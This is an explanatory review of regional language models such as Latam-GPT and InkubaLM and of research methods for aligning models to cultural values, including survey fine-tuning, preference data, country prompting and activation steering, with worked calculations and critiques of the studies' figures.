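Latam-GPT is the most ambitious attempt so far to build a language model for a whole region. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, and President Gabriel Boric launched the model on 10 February 2026. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) quotes Boric as saying that Latin America was defending "our identity and our right to exist". The number of partners varies by source and date. Rivero gives 33 institutional alliances in 15 countries, while the developers' model card, a page of technical information on Hugging Face, gives more than 75 institutions.

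The partners contributed material such as court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. The collection reportedly exceeded 8 terabytes. The model card lists a training corpus of about 297 billion tokens from 20 countries, which would be little more than one terabyte at four characters per token. If both figures are right, the team discarded most of what it collected or counted files in bulkier formats.

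The budget was small for a project of this kind. CENIA put in about $300,000 and the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean another $250,000. The rule of thumb for computation gives about 1.25 × 10²³ operations for training 70 billion weights on 297 billion tokens. If a rented processor manages 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the training would cost roughly $260,000, which suggests the budget is plausible. Meta's original training of the base model, on 15 trillion tokens, would cost about $13 million at the same rates.

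Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters, or weights. According to its model card, it is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B after continued pre-training and fine-tuning, and ordinary continued pre-training changes the values of a model's weights but not their number. In November 2025, Brookings gave a figure of around 50 billion, but Meta never released a Llama 3.1 of that size. The earlier figure may have described a plan that the team later dropped.

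The model card lists support for English and for Spanish and Portuguese, the languages of the region's former colonisers. It does not list Quechua, Guaraní or Mapudungun. Brookings cites CENIA's general manager as saying that meaningful representation of the region's full diversity will probably take at least a decade.

### What the regional text bought

Latam-GPT's developers released its weights on 1 June 2026 without any test results, so the language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests and published the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (2026). He used six tests in Spanish to compare Latam-GPT with Meta's own conversational version of Llama 3.1 70B and two newer, smaller open models. Two of the tests, CHOCLO and Trueque, measure knowledge of Latin America, and the other four measure general abilities.

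| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (104,847 questions) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school maths) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 50.4 | not valid | 52.0 |

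Latam-GPT's lead over Llama on CHOCLO is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of a percentage, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 0.15 points with this many questions. On Trueque, the standard error is 2.2 points, so Latam-GPT's 2.6-point lead over Llama could easily be luck, but Gemma's 12.8-point lead over Latam-GPT is too large for that. The CHOCLO result is also weaker evidence because CENIA's own project produced the benchmark, and outsiders can't check how much it overlaps with the training data without a published catalogue of that data.

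Most of Latam-GPT's advantage over the newer Gemma and Qwen models on CHOCLO seems to come from its base model, Llama 3.1, which beat Gemma by 6.3 points. The regional corpus added at most a couple of points. Llama may do better because it has more than twice as many weights and can store more obscure facts. Araujo argues that Gemma and Qwen trail because the relevant facts were never in their training data, but Llama had no special regional training either.

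That gain is small partly because Spanish was never scarce. The project's promoters say Spanish makes up about 4 per cent of the data used to train large models. At that share, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would hold 600 billion tokens of Spanish, twice the size of Latam-GPT's entire corpus.

Araujo thinks forgetting is the most likely cause of the losses on general tests. The table in Araujo's companion post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, compares Latam-GPT with a Llama model that Meta fine-tuned for conversation from the same base, rather than with the base itself. Some of the 15.7-point gap on MMLU-ProX could therefore reflect Meta's better fine-tuning. Araujo replies that fine-tuning normally raises such scores slightly, so a large drop suggests damage at the earlier training stage.

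A more mundane explanation is that Latam-GPT may have poor control over its output. On the three tests where it fell behind Llama, the model has to write out an answer. On HeadQA, where it held level, the testing software normally just compares the probabilities of the given options. A user has also reported on Latam-GPT's project page that the model sometimes repeats the word "assistant" in a loop. The developers could settle the question by releasing the version from before fine-tuning, which they had not done when Araujo ran the tests.

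Araujo suggests that the corpus and the tests may prove more valuable than the model, because anyone can use them with next year's models. One way to use the corpus is retrieval, which supplies a model with relevant text when a user asks a question. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) uses LatamQA to compare ordinary retrieval with a version that looks up facts in a network of linked people, places and things. Updating the stored text or facts is much cheaper than retraining a model with 70 billion weights, but retrieval does less for fluency, or for knowledge that nobody has written down as a fact.

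### UlizaLlama, InkubaLM and starting from scratch

Few languages have 297 billion tokens of text. UlizaLlama, Jacaranda Health's Swahili model, used 322 million, less than one nine-hundredth as many. Jacaranda also added Swahili entries to Llama 2's tokeniser so that it splits Swahili words into fewer tokens.

Lelapa AI instead trained its model, InkubaLM, from scratch. The model has 0.4 billion weights and was trained on 2.4 billion tokens, of which 1.9 billion were in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba and the rest in English and French (Tonja and colleagues, *InkubaLM*, 2024). It beat many larger models at judging the sentiment of a text and roughly matched some of them at translation. The comparison is now dated, since the other models were mostly small open models of the time.

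| Model | Starting point | Weights (billions) | New text (billions of tokens) | New computation (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | none | 0.4 | 2.4 | 6 |
| UlizaLlama | Llama 2 | 7 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | 70 | 297 | 125,000 |

The computation column is calculated from C ≈ 6ND and excludes the computation Meta had already used. UlizaLlama started from Meta's model, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it could draw on a great deal of English medical knowledge when it answered in Swahili. InkubaLM learned from only 2.4 billion tokens.

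Scarce text also limits the size of a model built from scratch. A common guideline is about 20 training tokens per weight, so the 1.9 billion tokens in InkubaLM's five African languages are enough for fewer than 100 million weights. Repeating the text a few times raises the limit somewhat. Adding English does too, but it brings back some of the dependence that the builders wanted to avoid. Still, Lelapa chose InkubaLM's vocabulary and training data itself, and a model of that size can run on a phone.

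### Regional models against the frontier

No published test seems to compare Latam-GPT with the strongest commercial models of late 2026, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Gemma 4, which has less than half as many weights and no special regional training, scored well above Latam-GPT on Trueque, the human-reviewed test.

PatagonIA, a commercial model for Chilean Spanish, did reasonably well in Karmim and colleagues' study, correctly answering 82.0 per cent of the questions on Spanish-speaking Latin America. The large and medium models from Mistral, a French company, scored 85.4 and 83.9 per cent. The researchers write that PatagonIA does not outperform GPT-4.1-mini either, but their results put it slightly ahead on Latin America (82.0 to 81.5 per cent) and behind only on Spain. Every model, including PatagonIA, did better on Spain than on Latin America.

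LatamQA probably overstates general models' knowledge of Latin America, because its questions were generated from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses for training. Testing models on questions that Wikipedia doesn't cover might show the benefit of training on a regional corpus of court records and textbooks.

The strongest case for a regional model comes from Basque, a small language. HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2* reports that the newer Latxa beat Meta's version of the same model by a wide margin in Basque. In a public contest where people compared answers, Latxa came third, behind versions of Claude and GPT-4o that are now well out of date.

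Regional training should help most where general models still perform poorly, such as on riddles in Lumasaba and Mongondow. But these languages also have the least text to train on.

### Meta's weights and Amazon's computers

Latam-GPT's developers describe a model "built entirely in the region". That is a fair description of the data collection and the people who did the work, but not of the weights, which began as Meta's, or the computers. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the first training used Amazon's cloud and that later versions would move to a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. Rivero puts the university's investment in its computing centre at $10 million.

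In October 2026, Microsoft agreed to give the project $250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud, to use by February 2027. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Latam-GPT already runs on Azure. The credits are worth nearly half the original budget, but CENIA can spend them only with Microsoft. Manuel Reyes, an engineering academic quoted in La Tercera's *Latam-GPT*, calls the model a valuable step but notes that it still depends on outside infrastructure.

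The two kinds of dependence differ in how easily CENIA could escape them. Meta cannot take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but its licence still applies and requires the official names of derived models to begin with "Llama". If Amazon or Microsoft raised its prices, CENIA could move the files elsewhere. It would need a powerful machine, because the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes (70 billion at two bytes each), and most schools and town halls could not run the model at full precision.

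CENIA has much less freedom to change the decisions Meta made when it built Llama. It can't inspect the training data or undo the choices behind it, and it inherits the limits of a 2024 design. To catch up, it must wait for a foreign company to release a newer model and then adapt that. Several companies release such models, so CENIA depends less on any one of them. It can train whichever base model is best on its own corpus, which arguably gives it more control than owning any particular set of weights would.

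Rivero doubts that the project can hold a market position, since a large company could tune its own product on Spanish and Portuguese data at little cost. He sees the project's value in the researchers it has trained and the networks it has created. He also recalls a fibre-optic network that South American governments announced in 2009 and never built, after political disagreements and funding shortfalls. A regional model needs new funding every year or two, regardless of which government is in office.

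### Standard languages and dialects

Even a model trained on plenty of local text learns mainly the written variety of a language. Madva and colleagues note that Indian languages often have a formal variety for school and print and quite different spoken ones, and that most training text is in the formal one. Kannada speakers in Bengaluru call money *duddu*, while those in Dharwad, some 400 kilometres away, call it *rokka*. A model that has rarely seen *rokka* will not use it and may treat it as an error.

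*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* calls such choices linguistic policies because they determine which speech counts as correct, even if nobody wrote them down as rules. The choices begin with the data, when transcribers have to put dialect speech into standard spelling. They continue in testing, where software compares each result with a single approved transcript and counts legitimate local forms as errors.

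The third place is the system's expectations about likely sentences. Many speech recognisers choose the text with the highest value of

P(audio | text) × P(text)

Speech recognition software scores a possible transcription by multiplying how well it fits the sound by how common it is in the training text. Suppose a speaker uses a dialect word, and the sound fits it four times as well as it fits a similar standard word. If the standard word is ten times as common in the training text, it scores higher by ten to four, and the system outputs it without flagging the change. Mixing Swahili and English in one sentence, which is normal in Nairobi, lowers the score in a similar way.

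The paper gives word error rates of 5 per cent for standard American English and 35 per cent for African American speech. The first figure looks wrong, because the 2020 study the paper cites reported averages of 19 per cent for white speakers and 35 per cent for Black speakers across five companies' systems. That is still a large gap, though the systems tested are now old.

Word error rate can hide mistakes in meaning. In Yoruba, the pitch of a syllable can change what a word means, so a transcript may have all the right letters but still get the meaning wrong. The paper recommends a separate tone error rate for such languages, and asks fluent speakers to judge whether the transcript preserves the meaning and level of politeness. It has not yet tested its proposed audit method, so the method's practical value is unknown. It also says communities should be able to keep some speech from being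 recognised by these systems, for privacy or custom.

There is a reasonable case for starting with a language's standard form. When a language has little text, dividing that text among five dialects leaves too little for each, and varied spellings break words into even more tokens. Schools teach the standard, and readers across a country can usually understand it. But standards can also come from colonial decisions. In 1928, delegates from Britain's East African territories met in Mombasa and chose the Zanzibar dialect as the basis for standard Swahili, mainly so that schools across the region could share books. Training only on that standard serves the most readers, but it also extends the colonial decision.

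Developers can pool the data and still label each text or recording by dialect, then report results for each dialect separately, which would at least show which speakers the model serves poorly. Dialects seem easier to support in speech than in language models. Under eight hours of recordings were enough for a usable Waikato-Maniapoto voice, while a language model needs far more text than has ever been written in most dialects.

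## Moving a model towards a culture by fine-tuning, prompting and steering

Continued pre-training can teach a model a region's words and facts, but it is an expensive and indirect way to change the model's opinions. Researchers who want a model to answer more like people in Jordan or Mexico mostly use cheaper methods. They fine-tune it on survey answers or on people's choices between replies, tell it in the prompt whose views to give, or steer it by adjusting its internal signals while it runs. Anyone can write a prompt, but fine-tuning requires open weights or an owner who sells the service, and steering requires access to the model's internal signals.

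### CultureLLM and one answer per culture

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) started with 50 World Values Survey questions. They defined nine cultures by language, so the "Arabic" answer to a question was the average answer from Jordan and Iraq. Because 50 examples are too few for fine-tuning, they had GPT-4 reword each question and swap in synonyms, while keeping each culture's answer the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give these answers. For example, it was trained to strongly agree for Arabic culture that men make better political leaders than women, and to disagree for the United States.

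A filter removed rewordings that strayed too far from the original, but it missed some. One printed example changes the goal of making one's parents proud into a hope to bring them "vanity".

Each fine-tuned model cost $6 through OpenAI's service. On average the models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent and roughly matched GPT-4. However, nearly all the tests involved classifying text, for instance as offensive, hateful or spam, and views on women in politics seem to have little to do with spam. Li and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5 often hedged where the tuned models gave a clear answer, which may partly explain the tuned models' higher scores.

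Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *From Surveys to Narratives*, when they applied the method to small open models. Training the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on survey data cut its share of unusable answers from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent, but its average score for spotting offensive text fell from 30.0 to 28.0 out of 100. Its score on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 45.4 to 42.8. Li and colleagues had found no such loss for GPT-3.5 on most of their reasoning and maths tests.

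Adilazuarda and colleagues then checked whether each tuned model had learned anything particular to its culture. If so, the Korean version should do best on Korean texts and the Turkish version on Turkish ones. Their measure averages this ratio over all the cultures:

own version's score on a culture's texts / best version's score on those texts

If the Korean version scores 30 on Korean texts and the Spanish version scores 40, Korean contributes 0.75 to the average. An average of 1 would mean that every version scored highest on texts from its own culture. Llama's average was 0.76. Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate local norms, raised it to 0.89, but Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 each gained only 0.02. Adding Wikipedia articles as well eliminated the gain in all three models.

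Da Silva and colleagues tried the CultureLLM recipe for Germany and Mexico on six open models, some of them much newer, and kept their four test questions out of the training data. Tuning for Mexico brought the models' average answer slightly closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning for Germany moved the models' written answers away from the German average, by 0.087. The models also became worse at reproducing how much groups within a country, such as the young and the old, differ. Their median score for this fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico. This would be expected, since training data with a single answer per culture contains no information about disagreement within that culture.

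### The trade-off between alignment and diversity

*Aligned but Flattened*, from September 2026, describes training models on individual survey respondents instead of averages. The researchers used six open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan, Bolivia and New Zealand. They trained on 20 respondents per country and tested on 80. Each prompt described a respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and asked the model to answer one of 31 survey questions as that person.

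They scored how similar two answers, a and b, are on a question with k options in order:

S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

For options without an order, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Two measures follow from it, both multiplied by 100:

alignment = average of S(model's answer as a person, that person's own answer)

diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer as one person, model's answer as a person from another country)

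Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points. It also cut every model's diversity to below 11, whereas real respondents score 37.9. The researchers ran the training twice, the second time without respondents from the United States and Australia.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after, 14 countries | Diversity after, without US and Australia | Gave the most common human answer, before (%) | After, 14 countries (%) |
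|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 40.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 40.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 40.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 38.5 | 52.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 40.2 | 54.8 |
| People | 37.9 | | | 50.0 | |

The researchers infer from these scores that a tuned model would give two people from different countries identical answers more than 90 per cent of the time. This does not strictly follow, because S gives partial credit for similar answers. On a four-point scale, answers one step apart count as two-thirds the same. If 30 per cent of pairs are one step apart and the rest are identical, diversity is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10, or 10 points, although only 70 per cent of the answers match. The caveat hardly matters for Gemma, whose diversity of 0.5 points leaves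 almost no room for different answers.

The way the researchers score alignment makes flattening pay. Suppose 60 per cent of a population answers A and 40 per cent answers B, and nothing in the personas reveals who is who. A model that always answers A matches 60 per cent of individuals. A model that answers in the true proportions matches

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

or 52 per cent of them. The model that has erased the minority therefore gets the higher score. Partial credit can have the same effect without any majority. If people split evenly across four ordered options, always choosing the second earns 66.7 points, while answering in proportion earns 58.3.

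The tuned models clearly settled on one answer per question, using between 1.1 and 1.7 different options on average, compared with 3.6 among people. That answer was the most common human one only about half the time, so the researchers' description of the models as anchored to the majority does not quite seem to fit their figures. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 100 per cent in the last column of the table, and none scores above 58.

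One question was about how far respondents trust people of another nationality. Most (53.8 per cent) said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "not very much", which 26.9 per cent of respondents chose. The researchers suggest that this option scores well because it is close to most other answers. But by their formula, always answering "somewhat" would have scored about 80, and always answering "not very much" about 74. The training sample may be a better explanation. The researchers deliberately chose varied responses for it, so its balance of answers probably differed from the population's.

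Some of the flattening may also come from the test, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. At that setting, a model that had correctly learned a 60/40 split would still give the more common answer every time. The untuned models varied more at the same setting, but a model's answers can also vary because of errors. And 37.9 is probably too high a target for any model given only a persona, because it includes differences between individuals that seven traits cannot predict.

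A rising average can hide losses for particular groups. Among the Nigerian respondents whom the models matched worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. With all 14 countries in the training data, three of the six models did better on such groups and three did worse. Without the dominant countries, the United States and Australia, all six did worse, even though Nigerians then made up a larger share of the data.

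The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models by recording the 100 most active units in every layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the units most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards. They think fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a narrow part of the model, but do not claim to have proved it. They tested only ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, so other kinds of training might cause less flattening.

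### Training on whole answer distributions

One alternative is to make the spread of answers itself the training target. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did this with the World Values Survey. A typical example asks how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. The target is the full result: 15.2 per cent very interested, 29.0 per cent somewhat, 28.3 per cent not very and 27.5 per cent not at all. The software reads the probability the model gives to each option, and training reduces

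loss = p₁ log(p₁/m₁) + p₂ log(p₂/m₂) + …

where p is the share of people who chose an option and m is the model's probability for it. With the 60/40 population, the loss is zero when the model also gives 60 and 40 per cent. If the model gives 99 and 1, the loss is about 1.18, and it grows without limit as the minority's share approaches zero. Erasing the minority is now the costly choice.

Cao and colleagues tuned seven models with LoRA on 46 countries, then tested them on African and middle-income countries left out of training, and on new questions. The chat version of Llama 3 8B improved from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match with the distribution of human answers. As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, and the tuned Llama still scored 0.786. About four-fifths of its improvement therefore did not depend on the country named, and came from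 learning how people in general distribute their answers across survey options. Across the seven models, that share ranged from just under half to nine-tenths.

For the African countries, the tuned Llama scored 0.881 on questions it had seen in training and 0.783 on new ones. All the models' predictions still varied less between countries than real answers do, and Cao and colleagues advise against using them in place of surveys. Da Silva and colleagues found that this kind of training preserved more of the differences between groups than CultureLLM's method did, but they compared the two on only one small model, with different training data.

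Learning a distribution of views suits simulated surveys better than advice, because a chatbot has to give each person one reply. A model that has learned the 60/40 split perfectly could advise four in ten users, chosen at random, to follow the minority view, which few people would consider respecting a minority.

### Preferences from several countries

Developers more often train chatbots on people's choices between replies. One common method, direct preference optimisation, takes a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one, and reduces

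loss = −log σ(β × (g₊ − g₋))

Here g₊ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply, g₋ is the same for the rejected reply, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The model learns whatever distinguishes the two replies, so if both express the same values, it learns nothing about values, regardless of who chose the preferred one.

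PRISM, a preference dataset from 2024, was designed to widen the range of people who choose between replies. Its participants come from 75 countries, but more than 65 per cent are white and over 40 per cent are from the United States and Britain, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that the replies on offer are too alike, a problem that better recruitment would not fix. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. When every reply is secular, their choices cannot reveal this difference.

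Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among model-generated replies to everyday prompts. The researchers had hand-picked some of the replies to reflect opposite ends of the cultural map's two axes. Preferences varied widely within every country. When the researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models in English, nearly all the replies were on the secular, self-expressive side. Zhang and colleagues say these replies align with only 41 per cent of people's preferences, meaning that 41 per cent of people scored at or above the lowest model scores on both axes. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional replies.

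Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because replies can differ in wording but express the same values. In sets of four replies sampled in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent included a traditional reply and 30 per cent a survival-oriented one. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. The models could evidently write traditional replies but rarely did unless asked for diverse values. Models trained on these sets learned all four kinds of values better than models trained on PRISM's original replies, which had come from 21 different models.

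The team used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. People explained 44 per cent of their choices. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so developers can study disagreement as well as averages. Only Brazil and India are outside Europe and North America, and none of the countries is in Africa. A language model also still writes every reply, so a Brazilian who prefers the religious one is choosing a model's version of a religious answer.

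Agarwal and colleagues cover more countries by not using human judges at this stage. They took the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4 per cent of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0 per cent using the synthetic examples, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The conversion therefore lost some of the differences between countries but kept most of them.

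Training on one country's examples reduced the model's average error on a separate measure of national culture by up to 27.7 per cent compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the tuned model's replies more typical of their country's values. The researchers had picked the prompts on which the models differed most, so ordinary users would notice a smaller difference. They could not run this test in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because their recruitment platform had too few people there. The dataset preserves much of the disagreement within each country, but the measure of national culture compares only national averages, so it cannot show whether the trained model does too.

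### Naming the country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues, who first placed models on the cultural map, proposed correcting them without further training by telling them which country to answer for. This "cultural prompting" brought the answers of GPT-4 and its next two successors closer to the survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open models and then used software to search for a better prompt. One language model proposes instructions. The software tries each on a group of countries, measures the average distance on the map between the model's answers and the countries' real answers, and keeps the instruction with the shortest distance. They then tested that instruction on countries left out of the search. The table shows average distances.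 Its last column is for the most successful search method, with a large model proposing the instructions.

| Model | No country named | Hand-written country prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Just naming the country accounted for much of the improvement, and the hand-written prompt remained the best for Llama 3.3. When a very small model proposed the instructions, the search sometimes produced worse prompts than the hand-written one. The gains were largest for countries furthest from the models' usual answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, optimisation brought the answers 4.29 units closer to Jordan's position but only 0.14 closer to that of the United States.

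The test used new countries but the same ten questions as the search, so the results show that a good instruction carries over from one country to another. They don't show that it would improve answers on other subjects or in ordinary conversation. Eren and colleagues work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and one use they suggest is analysing how other countries think about strategy, so a more accurate picture of Jordanians may be more useful to people studying Jordan than to Jordanians themselves.

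### Personas for groups within a country

A prompt can also describe a group within a country. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 214 World Values Survey questions as a typical Singaporean of a given age, sex, ethnicity or religion, or a combination of two of these. They counted an answer as correct if it was the group's most common one. GPT-4.1 was correct 57.4 per cent of the time. The smaller open models averaged 45.0 per cent and did better as young, male, Chinese or Christian personas than as older, Malay or Indian ones.

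Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small models on some groups, such as Malay women, and tested them on combinations the models had not been trained on, such as Malays aged 55 to 64. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on average. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that models can put together a persona from its parts. The models may instead have mostly learned Singapore's usual answers. The test questions were the same as the training questions, and for 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer. In written replies, which are closer to real use, the tuned models' success rate against GPT-4.1 on values rose by only 2.2 points.

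The paper also reports that tuning made the models less fair as measured by the size of their errors, but this result depends on how one compares the groups. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the largest average error both before and after tuning, though it fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale. The smallest average error fell from 0.232 to 0.145, so the gap between the largest and smallest narrowed from 0.081 to 0.070. Tan and colleagues measure the gap as a share of the largest error, and by that measure it widened from 26 to 33 per cent.

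Training on a group's most common answer repeats the 60/40 problem on a smaller scale, because the training target leaves out the views of, for example, a Malay Muslim who disagrees with most Malay Muslims. Tan and colleagues warn that such a model could encourage essentialist assumptions about these groups.

### Steering a model from the inside

Activation steering changes the signals that pass between a model's layers, without changing the weights or the prompt. These signals are long lists of numbers, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list, the steering vector, to the activations at chosen layers.

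To find such vectors, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used 600 dilemmas based on the ten questions behind the cultural map, half for building the vectors and half for testing. In one dilemma, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that staff choose themselves. The researchers gave the model the dilemma twice, once followed by the secular option and once by the traditional one, and recorded the activations each time. The steering vector is the average difference over n dilemmas:

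v = (1/n) × sum of (activations with secular option − activations with traditional option)

and steering changes the activations h to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only two numbers. In one dilemma the secular option gives (3, 1) and the traditional one (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). In another, the difference is (3, 1). The average is (2.5, 0). With α = 0.2, the software adds (0.5, 0) to the activations, so (4, 4) becomes (4.5, 4). A negative α pushes the model towards traditional values.

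Dang and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to the two options in a dilemma, rather than asking for its opinion, because one model refused up to 30 per cent of direct questions. As a check, they asked 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas. The two sets of answers were significantly related for only six of the ten topics, so the dilemmas partly measure something other than the survey questions do.

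In all three of the small models they tested, steering worked but was imprecise. The researchers measured this with an entanglement ratio:

E = movement on the other axis / movement on the intended axis

A value of 0 would mean perfect control. The actual values were between 0.72 and 0.81, so making a model more secular also made it more self-expressive, by about three-quarters as much. This is probably because the model's internal directions for the two kinds of values overlap. If the directions were 40 degrees apart, for example, pushing the model one unit along the first would also move it cos 40° = 0.77 units along the second, whereas at right angles it would not move along the second at all.

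Dang and colleagues point out that human values are linked too. Across countries, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474, so a country one standard deviation more secular than average tends to be about half a standard deviation more self-expressive. The link seems to be tighter in models than across countries, although the two figures use different scales. This makes it harder to steer a model towards some cultures than others. Russia, for example, combines secular values with an emphasis on survival, so a vector that makes a model more secular would also make it more self-expressive, moving it away from Russia on that axis.

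Combining steering with a detailed country profile in the prompt brought the answers closer to the survey than either method alone. It also reduced Llama's entanglement from 0.72 to 0.53, but in dilemmas about work, entanglement stayed at 0.80 or above for all three models. The combination modestly reduced general ability. On a test of academic knowledge, Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent to between 53.0 and 53.6 per cent, depending on how the researchers built the vector, while Llama and Qwen lost between 1.0 and 3.4 points.

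## A design for switching values by context

Fine-tuning and steering usually adapt a model to one population at a time, and fine-tuning tends to flatten the differences within that population. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, proposed in 2024 that a model have many removable sets of values and switch between them as the situation changes. The design grew out of his argument that today's alignment, by which he means the training and controls that follow pre-training, is colonial.

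### Moral absolutism as a colonial mechanism

Colonial powers changed what conquered peoples believed about right and wrong. Varshney relies on an account in which Western rule in India pushed aside a long tradition of moral argument by treating it as religion and therefore irrational. He thinks AI companies do something similar through closed models, universal rules and explicit commands.

A business that can use a model only through its owner's service must accept the owner's idea of good behaviour. OpenAI lets customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, but Varshney calls this superficial because customers cannot undo the underlying model's moral training.

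The rules come mainly from Western philosophy, which in his view looks for principles that bind everyone. Companies want answers that are helpful, harmless and honest, and he asks whom the answers help and how they are honest. He adds that the firms that supply human raters can withhold pay from workers who don't follow the company's standards, so the workers' own values disappear.

He objects to the form of commands. Constitutions, system prompts and instructions to raters are all explicit statements, whereas many societies have taught morality through stories, sculpture, dance and ritual. Training a model on pictures as well as text would not fix this, because he is concerned with the difference between giving an order and teaching by analogy.

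These complaints are less closely connected than Varshney suggests. The owner of a closed model could offer a choice of moral outlooks, and the chat version of Llama 2 had open weights but a single set of rules, which Meta chose. Varshney also discloses that his employer belongs to the AI Alliance, which promotes open models, so he has an interest in arguing against closed ones.

He sets four requirements for decolonial alignment:

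- The model is open enough for application developers to tune it to their users' norms and to local rules.
- Nobody assumes that values are universal. They come from the communities that will use the model, and depend on context and relationships.
- People can express values in forms other than commands.
- The methods are cheap and accessible enough for those communities to use.

Varshney explains the last requirement with a story from the *Mahābhārata*, an Indian epic. Droṇa, who teaches archery to princes, refuses to teach a tribal boy called Ekalavya. The boy practises in front of a statue of Droṇa and becomes the best archer in the world. Droṇa then demands his right thumb as a teacher's fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney argues that open access to a model means little if a community cannot afford to use it.

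### Common and particular duties

The design's central idea comes from Hindu moral thought, in which *dharma* means roughly right conduct. Sādhāraṇa-dharma covers common duties, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. Viśeṣa-dharma covers duties that depend on context, including a person's station, skills, family and relationships. Varshney's examples are a soldier who believes in not harming others but may kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor who believes in truth but may lie to a patient to prevent shock. Some particular duties have no corresponding common duty.

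People learn particular duties largely from stories. A father and son with a dilemma can look for a father and son in the epics who faced a similar one, and a teacher and pupil can adapt the same story to their own situation. The texts often contradict one another. Varshney considers this a strength and repeats a description of Hinduism as an "open-source" religion, which anyone may extend or dispute. He says other relational ethics, including Ubuntu, have not yet challenged moral absolutism, though they have challenged the other colonial mechanisms.

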